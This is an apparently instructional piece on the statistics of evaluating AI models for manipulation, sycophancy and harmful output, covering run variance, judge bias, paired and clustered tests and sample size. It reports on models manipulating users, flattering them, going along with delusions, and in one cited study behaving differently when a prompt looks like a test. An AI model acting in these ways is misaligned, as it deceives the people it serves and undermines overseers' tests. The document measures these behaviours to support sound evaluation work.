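These results are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues measured each model's own score and Wang measured differences between models. In the invented case, suppose each model contributes half of the assumed run variance, or 0.063. Item variance is then 0.065 for the older model and 0.111 for the newer one, so it exceeds run variance for each model. In a comparison, many items that elicit manipulation from one model also elicit it from the other, so this shared part cancels and only 0.060 of item variance remains. Chance variation between runs doesn't cancel, so the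 two run variances add up to 0.126. Repeated runs may therefore add little precision to one model's manipulation rate but a lot to a comparison. Temperature also explains some of the disagreement, since Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low setting of 0.3.

Manipulation may not behave like coding. All of these tests have right and wrong answers, and a program can check the code in the two coding studies. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) covers open-ended writing instead. Twelve models suggested uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each. Differences between responses from the same model to the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 34% of the variance in how many ideas there were. These shares would change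 with a different mix of models and prompts, so they can't be applied directly to manipulation. They show that two scores from the same responses can differ greatly in how much they vary from run to run.

Larsen's refusal tests are closer to manipulation than the coding problems are, and they show a similar pattern, with most prompts getting the same grade on every try. If manipulation tests did too, repeated runs would only modestly improve the estimate of a single model's rate. But grades may vary more for manipulation, because refusing an openly harmful request may be a more clear-cut decision than leaving a defect out of a sales pitch. A developer can easily check this by running its own items three times.

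### Lowering the temperature is no cure

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. His example is a true/false test on which a model answers "true" with a different probability for each question, and all probabilities from 0% to 100% are equally common. At a normal temperature, the item variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0% or 100%. The run variance disappears, but the item variance triples to 1/4. One run is as noisy as before, and extra runs no longer reduce the noise.

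Lowering the temperature can also change the average. In another of Miller's examples, the probabilities lie between one-third and 100%, and the average rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero. For a rare behaviour, the measured rate can fall instead. Suppose a model chooses between an honest and a manipulative reply by writing a single letter, with a 15% chance of picking the manipulative one on each item. At temperature zero it would pick the honest reply on all 120 items. The developer would report a rate of 0%, with an upper bound of about 2.5%, for a model that manipulates in 15% of ordinary uses. Full-length responses involve many choices, so the effect on them is harder to predict.

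One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero, while another scored about the same at both settings. The spread between runs was no smaller at temperature zero for any agent, and for some it was larger. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each of their reasoning tests 30 times and also found about as much spread at temperature zero as at 0.7. Manipulation tests should use the temperature that users will get.

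For tests that need only a single-letter choice, Miller suggests reading the probabilities of the letters directly from the model, if the developer has access to them. This removes the run variance without changing the temperature, but it doesn't work for a free conversation.

### Noise from the judge model

A judge model may give the same response different grades. If it grades each new response separately, the run variance already includes this random error, so more runs reduce its effect on the average.

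To find out how much grading adds to the run variance, the developer can have the judge grade a random sample of responses a second time. Suppose 6 of 100 responses get a different grade. The variance from grading is half the disagreement rate, or 0.03 for each model, and 0.06 for the difference between the two. Grading would then account for nearly half of the assumed run variance of 0.126. Grading each response several times and averaging the grades would reduce the variance from grading. This can take less compute than generating new responses, especially when each one is a long conversation. Better grading can also help. Potatmitis and colleagues tried changing the temperature, the prompts, the reasoning effort and the quality of the evaluator, and only the evaluator affected the variance.

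The sample has to come from all the responses, because rechecking only those that the judge called manipulative can lower the measured rate but can't raise it.

Repeated runs do not correct steady bias in the judge, because a judge that overlooks politely worded guilt-tripping will overlook it in all ten runs. If it misses a fifth of each model's manipulative responses, the measured rates fall from 15% and 22.5% to 12% and 18%, and the gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 6. If the newer model manipulates more subtly, and the judge misses a third of its cases but none of the older model's, both models score 15% and the test shows no rise.

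Only an outside standard, usually human graders, can reveal steady bias. Researchers often have people grade a small sample, report that the judge mostly agrees with them, and then use the judge's grades as if they were correct. Arawjo shows how this can fail, using 860 real pieces of student writing on four topics. A panel of six judge models agreed with human raters well enough to earn the conventional label "substantial agreement". Yet the panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores for all the texts did not (p = 0.47). The panel had rated one topic too generously and another too harshly, which the overall agreement figure did not show.

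Arawjo's package evalstats corrects for such bias with a method called prediction-powered inference. People must grade a random sample of the responses the judge has graded, and in a comparison of two models the sample must cover the same items for both. The software estimates the judge's average error from that sample, adjusts the scores, and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about the error. On the student writing, the corrected test found no significant difference. Anyone who adjusts the judge's instructions should use data outside the sample, or the judge will look more accurate than it is. Evalstats does not run the correction with fewer than 15 human grades per model, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

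Thirty human grades don't buy much precision. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human grades the corrected result is worth:

equivalent human grades = *h* / ( 1 − *ρ*² ( 1 − *h* / *n* ) )

Here *h* is the number of responses that people graded, *n* is the number that the judge graded, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of grades. Arawjo advises aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. With *h* = 30, *n* = 120 and *ρ*² = 0.4, the result is about as precise as one from 43 human grades. The newer model's standard error would be about 6.4 points instead of 3.8. The 3.8 figure assumed a judge without bias, so it was not a realistic standard error for what human graders would have found.

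With one run per item, people could grade all 240 responses without an automated judge. Ten runs per item produce 2,400 responses, which makes a judge hard to avoid. Evalstats can't yet combine its judge correction with repeated runs. In principle, the developer could work around this by treating each item's average grade as a single score and having people grade every run of 30 randomly chosen items, but for two models that means 600 human grades.

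### Noise from the simulated user

In tests with a simulated user, the user's messages also vary from run to run. If the simulated customer mentions a tight budget in one run, the tested model has a chance to apply pressure that it lacks in another. Each run should therefore be a complete new conversation. If the evaluator saves the first two turns of one conversation and starts every run from the third, the measured variance between runs will be too small because it leaves out the variation in those early turns.

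Replaying a fixed script of user messages would remove this noise, but it would also change the test, because a scripted user can't become suspicious, give in or ask a follow-up question. A script therefore suits a test like the sales task of Zaman and colleagues better than a conversation in which pressure builds over several turns.

Simulated users can have a steady bias too. A simulated user that agrees with everything may give the tested model no reason to apply pressure, and more runs won't correct that. The developer can rerun a random subset of its items with a different model playing the user. If the rates of both tested models move by similar amounts, the comparison between them holds up. If the gap between them changes by much more than run variance would explain, the reported rise depends on which model plays the user, and the developer should report results separately for each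 simulated user.

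## Compare two models on the same prompts, allowing for related prompts

The rough test of the developer's 7.5-point rise did not allow for both models getting the same 120 items, or for those items coming in groups of four wordings. A confidence interval for the gap can allow for both.

### Unpaired and paired standard errors

An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items. Its standard error combines the standard errors of the two models:

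unpaired standard error = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

The standard error is 3.3 points for the older model and 3.8 for the newer one, which gives a standard error of 5.0 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the rise runs from −2.3 to +17.3 points.

A paired comparison works item by item. The developer scores an item +1 if only the newer model manipulated, −1 if only the older one did, and 0 if both did the same. That gives 16 items at +1, 7 at −1 and 97 at 0, so the average is 9/120, again 7.5 points. The standard error now depends on how much these differences vary:

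paired standard error = √( variance of the differences / *n* )

The variance is the 0.186 used earlier, so the standard error is 3.9 points and the interval runs from −0.2 to +15.2.

Pairing helps because some items tempt both models. The newer model manipulated on 11 of the 18 items where the older one did (61%), but on only 16 of the other 102 (16%). If the developer had happened to write milder items, both scores would have fallen and the gap would have changed less. Miller gives a formula for the size of this benefit:

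paired standard error = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂ )

Here *r*, the correlation between the two models' grades on the same items, is 0.39. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. Without pairing, the developer would have needed about 195 items per model to reach the same precision.

If *r* is zero, the two formulas give the same standard error. If *r* is negative, because items that elicit manipulation from one model tend not to elicit it from the other, the unpaired formula gives a standard error that is too small. So when both models answered the same items, the developer should use the paired formula even if it gives a wider interval.

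### The exact paired test

The paired interval barely includes zero, but it relies on the bell-curve formula, which is unreliable for small counts. The two models' results differ on only 23 items, and an exact test works directly with those 23.

If neither model were more manipulative than the other, each of the 23 items on which they differed would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The newer model "won" 16 of them. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 23 tosses 4.7% of the time, and a split at least this uneven in either direction 9.3% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.09. This is the exact McNemar test, which doesn't use the 97 items on which the models agreed.

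The exact test is more cautious than it needs to be. When 23 items differ, a 16–7 split gives a p-value of 9.3% and the next possible split, 17–6, gives 3.5%, so a test meant to allow false alarms 5% of the time raises them only 3.5% of the time. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports the false-alarm rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 situations with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

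Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against reporting the exact test. In the example, the mid-p value is 6.4%. If one item had gone the other way, both tests would have given p-values below 5%, so the evidence for a rise is borderline, even before allowing for the groups of four.

### When a comparison can't be paired

Pairing requires each model's result on each item. If the developer replaced some items between the two tests, it can pair only the items that appear in both. Simulated conversations can be paired when both models start from the same scenario, even though the conversations soon diverge. Experiments in which each person talks to only one model have no such pairs.

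Outside readers often can't pair the results because the developer published only totals. Suppose a safety document reported only that the older model manipulated on 18 of 120 items and the newer one on 27 of the same 120. Those totals would fit a newer model that manipulated on all 18 of the older one's items plus 9 more, for which the exact test gives a p-value of 0.004. They would also fit two models that never manipulated on the same item, for which it gives about 0.23. Readers could run the test themselves if the developer published the four counts from its table. Miller recommends reporting the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation in every comparison.

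### Four wordings are not four pieces of evidence

Suppose a test includes four wordings of one scenario, in which the model sells a savings plan with a hidden fee. If the newer model is inclined to hide the fee, it will probably do so in most of the four. After the first response, the other three therefore add much less information than responses to three new scenarios would.

The design effect is the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance:

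design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items in each group, or cluster, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If *ρ* is 0, the design effect is 1 and grouping loses no information. If *ρ* is 1, all four wordings always give the same result, so the design effect is 4 and the 120 items provide only as much information as 30 independent items.

With a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, so the 120 items give about as much information as 69 unrelated ones. The standard error grows by √1.75, from 3.9 to 5.2 points, and the paired interval widens to about −2.7 to +17.7. This is close to the unpaired interval because the gain from pairing and the loss from grouping nearly cancel here, though in another test one could easily outweigh the other.

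Small correlations matter when clusters are large. If a developer generated 100 variations of each scenario, a correlation of 0.02 would almost triple the variance.

### Calculating a clustered standard error

The developer doesn't have to guess the correlation. It can calculate a clustered standard error from the results by adding up the differences within each scenario. Suppose the 16 items at +1 and the 7 at −1 fall into the 30 scenarios like this:

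| Sum of the four differences in a scenario | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 2 |

The average sum is 9/30, or 0.3. The developer subtracts 0.3 from each scenario's sum, squares the results and adds them up, which gives 38.3. Then

clustered standard error = √38.3 / 120 = 0.052

or 5.2 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. If the wordings had been unrelated, positive and negative differences would have cancelled more often within scenarios, and the sums would have stayed closer to 0.3.

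Miller made the same adjustment to the scores of Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
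| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

On DROP, the design effect was about 9, so more than 9,600 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. MGSM is the closest to a test with several wordings per scenario, and its design effect implies a correlation of roughly 0.28 between scores on related questions.

These ratios apply to one model's score. In a paired comparison, *ρ* is the correlation between the differences in the two models' scores, and it may be lower. If a scenario tempts both models equally in all four wordings, all four differences are zero and the scenario's influence cancels. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models propose research ideas, made six comparisons between models for each set of background papers. Treating each set as a cluster widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking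 of the models. In the invented case, clustering widens the interval by 32%.

### Choosing the cluster

Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit that the evaluator sampled at random. Few developers sample scenarios at random, but they can still apply the advice by asking which parts of the test they created independently. This developer came up with 30 scenarios and then reworded each one, so the scenario is the cluster. Clustering by scenario also accounts for any correlation within a scenario, including between repeated runs of an item and between graded turns in one conversation. If each conversation has its own scenario, the conversation is the cluster.

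Deciding whether to cluster by topic is harder. Suppose the 30 scenarios cover six topics, such as money, health and relationships, with five scenarios each. If the developer wants to know only about those six topics, it can cluster by scenario. If the six are meant to represent everything that users discuss, the result also depends on which topics happened to be chosen, so the topic is the cluster.

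Clustering at too fine a level causes many false alarms. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, demonstrated this with survey records of up to 1.5 million American teenagers. They invented policies that began in randomly chosen states in random years, then tested whether each policy had affected the teenagers' working hours, employment or schooling. A sound test would find an effect of these made-up policies about 5% of the time. Tests that ignored clustering found one 42% to 62% of the time. Tests that treated each state in each year as a separate cluster found one 19% to 32% of the time, because a state's results are similar from year to year. Tests that clustered by state found one between 5% and 10% of the time.

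Clustering too coarsely makes intervals wider than necessary. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two common rules for choosing the level. One is to use the coarsest practical level, which is risky when it leaves only a few clusters. The other is to use the level that gives the largest standard error, which they consider safer, though it may miss some real differences. Under the second rule, the developer would calculate the standard error clustered by scenario and again by topic, and report the larger.

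### Sycophancy through the app and through the API

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the same models through two channels. Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users too readily. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software, while most people use a website or app. Comparing one model through two channels raises the same statistical problems as comparing two models.

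The researchers sampled 1,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They sent each post to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, once through the API at default settings and three times through the website. A judge model graded whether each response validated the poster, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's framing of events. For a fourth measure, they took 1,000 conflicts, each told from both sides, and counted a model as sycophantic if it told both sides that they weren't at fault. Each conflict gets one score for its two related responses, so their similarity can't distort the standard error.

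Each model gave four responses to every post, so the researchers used generalised estimating equations, a form of regression, clustered by prompt to allow for similarity among responses to the same post. Many of the gaps were so large that any reasonable method would have led to the same conclusion. ChatGPT accepted the author's framing in 62.8% of responses through the API and about 93% through the website. DeepSeek sided with both parties to a conflict 82.3% of the time through the API and 43.0% through the website.

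The smaller gaps, of three to five points, were less stable even with 1,000 prompts. Gemini accepted the author's framing 63.4% of the time through the API, and 58.2%, 60.4% and 58.2% of the time in the three website runs. Klem and Peters analysed each run separately and found that the first and third gaps were clearly significant (p = 0.005 and 0.007) but the second was not (p = 0.56). They had multiplied each p-value by 12 to allow for 12 tests, and the second was just under 0.05 before that adjustment.

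All three comparisons also use the same API run. If Gemini gave unusually sycophantic responses in that run, all three gaps would be off in the same direction. An extra API run at temperature zero produced almost the same rate, 63.5%, which makes this less likely.

Clustering by prompt doesn't correct the judge model's errors. Two people graded a sample of 100 responses for framing. Where they agreed, they found that 30% of responses accepted the author's framing, while the judge found 52%. This check combined API and website responses, so it can't show whether the judge was equally strict with both. The measure based on two-sided conflicts doesn't use a judge model, so its large gaps are more trustworthy.

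### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. For the developer's test it has four steps:

1. Draw 30 scenarios at random from the 30 in the test. The same scenario can come up more than once.
2. Keep all four items of each scenario drawn, with both models' results.
3. Calculate the gap between the two models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

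Resampling whole scenarios keeps related wordings together, and using the same draws for both models keeps their results paired. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes a function that resamples clusters this way. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of how well models protect people from AI-written scams, applies the method to 20 families of scenarios, with the same draws for every model. It cautions that its intervals describe variation among the families the researchers constructed and guarantee nothing about real use.

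For a plain difference between two rates, the bootstrap's standard error settles at the same 5.2 points as the formula, so the developer gains nothing by using it. The bootstrap is more useful for scores that aren't simple averages. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures sycophancy by adding a hint to a prompt, such as "It's certainly A" or "It's certainly not A". Its score divides how often the model picks an answer when the hint favours it by how often it does so when the hint opposes it, then takes the base-10 logarithm. A score of 1 means the model picks the answer ten times as often when the hint favours it. When either rate is close to zero, the distribution of scores across samples can be very lopsided, so the bell-curve formula is a poor fit.

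Bhalla and Gligorić resampled the 500 base prompts in each of three datasets 5,000 times and recalculated the score each time. Resampling base prompts kept the two hinted versions of each prompt together. To compare weaker and stronger hints, they used paired tests on the same 500 prompts.

A bootstrap can't repair a score that depends on an arbitrary choice. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added 0.000001 to both shares. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 under one strongly worded hint. With 500 prompts, the formula gives that score only if the model never picked the answer when the hint opposed it and picked it about 93% of the time when the hint favoured it. Adding 0.001 instead would have given a score of about 3. The bootstrap interval would not reflect this dependence, just as it shrinks to zero width when a test finds no manipulation.

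### Too few clusters

Clustered methods estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, so with few clusters they are unreliable and their standard errors tend to be too small. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and puts the false-alarm rate of a 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

MacKinnon and colleagues argue that no number of clusters is safe in general. Twenty can be enough in favourable cases, but 200 are too few in unfavourable ones, especially when one cluster is much larger than the others. In a simulation with half the data in a single cluster, the false-alarm rate approached 50%. The developer's equal groups of four avoid the problem of unequal sizes. However, 15 of the 30 scenarios show no difference between the models, so the estimate of the variation depends heavily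 on the other 15.

The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each scenario and run an ordinary t-test on the 30 averages. The t-test uses a multiplier that depends on the number of clusters, here 2.05 instead of 1.96, and gives a slightly larger standard error. The interval becomes −3.2 to +18.2 points and the p-value is about 0.16. If the clusters differ in size, MacKinnon and colleagues suggest a jackknife standard error, which measures how much the result changes when each cluster is left out in turn. With equal clusters and a simple average, the jackknife gives the same answer as the t-test.

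They also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap in almost every case. For a simple gap like this one, it amounts to flipping the signs of the scenario sums. If the two models were equally manipulative, a scenario with a sum of +2 could just as well have had a sum of −2. The developer can therefore try every combination of plus and minus signs on the 15 nonzero sums, 32,768 in all. In 22% of them, the total is at least as far from zero as the observed 9. With either method, the rise is well short of statistical significance.

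The sign-flipping method also shows when a test has too few clusters to be useful. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns, so even if all five point the same way, the p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. A developer who clusters by topic and has only five topics therefore can't get a significant result at the 5% level with this method.

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), correcting for related prompts made little practical difference. A wild cluster bootstrap with the 22 tasks as clusters raised the p-value for the paper's main result from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

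The correction mattered more in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. It had 20 items with 84 responses each. For one result on harmful responses, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap that resampled whole items gave 0.18. Harmful responses were so rare in some resamples that the standard errors became unstable. The researchers kept 0.025 as their main figure, noting that 99.5% of the resamples showed an effect in the same direction. Although the bootstrap was unstable, the smaller p-value isn't reliable with only 20 items, and the result is best read as suggestive. Tests of manipulation are likely to have the same problem, because manipulation can be just as rare.

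### If the conclusion covers only these items

So far the goal has been to learn about scenarios that the developer didn't write. Occasionally only the test items matter, as with a driving test whose questions are published. Chance in the choice of items then doesn't affect the answer, and neither does clustering, because separate runs of related items are still independent. The only remaining uncertainty comes from run variance and any error by the judge.

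With the earlier assumed run variance of 0.126, the standard error of the gap is √(0.126 / 120), or 3.2 points, and the interval runs from +1.1 to +13.9. The same 240 responses would thus support the claim that the newer model manipulates more on these 120 items, but not that it manipulates more in similar situations.

The developer can't make even the narrow claim from its current data, because 0.126 is an assumed value and measuring the real one takes repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how large a test must be when a language model does the grading, used three runs per item for this reason.

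The developer might care about exactly these 30 scenarios but regard the four wordings as examples of the many ways a user could put each one. The analysis would then account for chance in the choice of wordings but not in the choice of scenarios. Messing treats wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the task, answer format and scoring method the same. A wording that adds a deadline or makes the customer sound more anxious changes how tempting the situation is, so it is closer to a new scenario.

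## Choose the number of scenarios and runs before testing

After allowing for related wordings, the developer could say only that the change lay between a fall of 3.2 points and a rise of 18.2. It could have predicted an interval about this wide before sending any prompts. To do the calculation, the developer needs the size of change it wants to catch, the risks of error it accepts, and a rough estimate of how noisy the scores are.

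### The smallest change that matters

The developer should start with the smallest change that would alter a decision, such as whether to delay a release or add a safeguard. Suppose that is a rise of 5 percentage points.

The 7.5-point gap from the last test would be a poor basis for choosing the size of the next one, because small tests that find a striking gap tend to overstate it. A test planned to detect a 7.5-point rise needs fewer than half as many items as one planned to detect a 5-point rise, so it would probably miss a true rise of 5 points.

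### The sample-size formula

For a paired comparison on unrelated items, Miller gives the number of items needed. At the 5% significance level and 80% power, the formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( item variance + run variance₁ / *K*₁ + run variance₂ / *K*₂ ) / *δ*²

- *δ* is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect, here 0.05. Because the formula squares it, halving *δ* takes four times as many items.
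- 1.96 is the number of standard errors a gap must reach to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all tests would fall short. For 80% of tests to succeed, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. For 90% power, 0.84 becomes 1.28, and the test needs a third more items.
- The item variance measures how much the true gap between the models differs from item to item. In the invented case it is 0.060.
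- The two run variances belong to the older and newer models, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of runs per item. Each run variance is 0.063 here, which gives the total of 0.126 used earlier.

With ten runs per item, the bracketed term is 0.060 + 0.0126 = 0.0726, so *n* is 7.85 × 0.0726 / 0.0025, or about 228 unrelated scenarios. With one run, *n* is about 584. Miller's example, with a total variance of 0.111 and a target of 3 points, needs 969 questions. He suggests new tests contain at least 1,000.

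### What a test of fixed size can detect

Often the number of items is already settled. Solving the same formula for *δ* gives the minimum detectable difference:

*δ* = 2.80 × √( ( item variance + run variance₁ / *K*₁ + run variance₂ / *K*₂ ) / *n* )

The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is 2.80 standard errors, whereas an observed gap is significant at 1.96. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison with one run. Pairing or averaging over runs lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A true difference equal to one of these thresholds would go undetected half the time, so the minimum detectable differences are about 40% larger.

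For the developer's items, the item variance in the formula needs adjusting because the four wordings of a scenario share much of it. With the earlier correlation of 0.25, the value to enter is 0.060 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.186, or about 0.20. The run variances stay the same because chance variation is independent between runs.

| Runs per item | 120 unrelated scenarios | 30 scenarios in four wordings |
|---|---|---|
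| 1 | 11.0 points | 14.6 points |
| 2 | 9.0 points | 13.1 points |
| 5 | 7.5 points | 12.1 points |
| 10 | 6.9 points | 11.8 points |
| No limit | 6.3 points | 11.4 points |

The developer's test, with 30 scenarios and one run, could reliably detect only a rise of at least 14.6 points, enough to roughly double the older model's rate. If the true rise were 7.5 points, the test would have had about a 30% chance of detecting it. With 30 scenarios, the test could not have reliably detected a 5-point rise, no matter how many runs the developer added.

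This floor exists because the developer wants to know about scenarios it did not write. If the claim covers only these 120 items, the item variance does not add to the uncertainty, and ten runs could detect a gap of 2.9 points.

### Estimating the variances

The variances must come from earlier data with repeated runs. Miller recommends sampling whole clusters, because a sample with one wording from each scenario would not show how closely wordings of the same scenario resemble one another. The developer already has one run of 120 items on two models. Two more runs of each would require 480 responses and let the developer measure the split between item and run variance instead of assuming it. The developer should take only the variances from this pilot, because it is too small to measure the gap between the models.

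The variances are also uncertain. The total of 0.186 depends on the 23 items (19%) on which the two models differed. The Wilson interval for that share runs from 13% to 27%, so with one run and unrelated items, the minimum detectable difference could be from 9.1 to 13.2 points. Across that interval, the number of items needed to detect a given difference varies by a factor of about two.

Adding runs to a pilot does little to reduce this uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues used half of their programming problems to predict the factor by which unlimited runs could reduce the variance on the other half. The factor was 1.34 for the median model. Predictions from pilots with two or three runs were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. Using all five runs only lowered the error to 0.16, because the remaining error came from the choice of problems.

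A developer can plan for the less favourable end of the range, or test in two stages and recalculate the variances after the first. (Recalculating the *gap* halfway and stopping when it looks significant would raise the false-alarm rate.)

### Where to spend the budget

Four designs would each give the developer 80% power to detect a 5-point rise:

| Design | Scenarios to write | Responses from both models |
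|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 584 | 1,168 |
| One wording, four runs | 288 | 2,304 |
| Four wordings, one run each | 256 | 2,048 |
| Four wordings, ten runs each | 167 | 13,360 |

Adding new scenarios is a more efficient use of responses than rewording or rerunning existing ones. In the previous table, a test with 120 unrelated scenarios, each run once, can detect a change of 11.0 points with 240 responses. A test with 30 scenarios in four wordings, each run ten times, uses 2,400 responses and can only detect a change of 11.8 points. When scenarios take a lot of work to write, rewording them is slightly better than rerunning them, because it averages out chance variation from the wording as well as from the run. This holds only if the wordings describe the same situation.

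Zhou and colleagues likewise advise using the budget left after the pilot on new problems. In their data, repeated runs became worthwhile once a new problem used more of the budget than about 3.5 responses. Misjudging this ratio widens the interval only slightly. Five runs per problem would be the best number if a new problem used as much of the budget as about 88 responses. If the true ratio were ten times higher, five runs would make the interval 1.3% wider than the ideal design, and if it were a tenth as high, 9% wider.

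Dividing a fixed number of responses carefully between new tasks and repeats may give a narrower interval for a single model's score. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, then use the disagreement between repeats to tighten the interval. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6% for the same 1,100 responses. The method helps most when repeats rarely disagree, and a developer would have to check whether that is true of manipulation tests.

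Miller's formula has no term for the judge model, so the sample size it gives can look sufficient even when the judge is the largest source of error. On 141 graded safety responses, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Using five wordings and repeating every grading call eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Nearly all the responses were harmless, and the judges disagreed mainly about a few borderline ones. Manipulation tests probably have more borderline cases, so adding a second and third judge may help more than adding a tenth run.

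If the developer can't run any adequate design, it can accept more false alarms. Raising the significance level from 5% to 20% lowers the multiplier from 2.80 to 2.12, so 30 scenarios in four wordings with ten runs could detect a change of 8.9 points instead of 11.8. The higher false alarm rate is reasonable if an alarm leads only to a larger retest.

### When manipulation is rare

The same proportional change is much harder to detect when a behaviour is rarer. If two models answer separate sets of unrelated items, detecting a rise from 15% to 22.5% takes about 420 items per model. Detecting a rise from 1.5% to 2.25%, also an increase of half, takes about 5,100. xAI scored Grok 4 at 4% and Grok 4.20 at 2% for going along with delusions. If those were the true rates, telling them apart would take about 1,100 conversations with each model.

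Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did this calculation for eight widely used sets of safety prompts. Kaur assumed that the older model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts and the newer one to 0.5%, and simulated a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The power to detect this improvement ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, reached 22.6%. For 80% power, a developer would need about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 for a two-sided test.

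With 250 prompts, the older model would produce 2.5 harmful responses on average and the newer one 1.25, so even a perfect judge would have very few to count. The percentages show only what tests of these sizes could detect at the assumed 1% rate, since XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. At a rate of 8%, four of the eight sets had enough power. Pairing the two models' grades on the same prompts would also help. If the grades correlated at 0.39, as in the invented case, about 2,300 prompts would be enough for the one-sided test.

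Running each prompt many times reveals rare behaviour that a single response can miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The second figure grows with the number of runs, so it is not a rate of harm. False positives from the judge can also inflate it. Even if every response were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests.

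The rates also varied enormously with wording. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated one-in-eight-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 paraphrases, none written to trick the model, raised it to 28%. When a behaviour is rare, a few wordings may account for most of the risk, and a small set of test items can easily miss them all.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. It matched ordinary sampling's results with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and the method also worked for sycophancy on 20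 leading questions. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside evaluators don't. It reduces only the run noise, so the developer still needs many different items.

### What a clean result can establish

Detecting a difference between two low rates is harder than showing that one rate is low. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of producing no failures on 520 independent prompts, while a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance.

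Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours one possible rate over another that is twice as high. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, which is very weak evidence. To favour the lower rate by a factor of ten, a clean test needs 458 prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result favours the lower rate by less than a factor of two once the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

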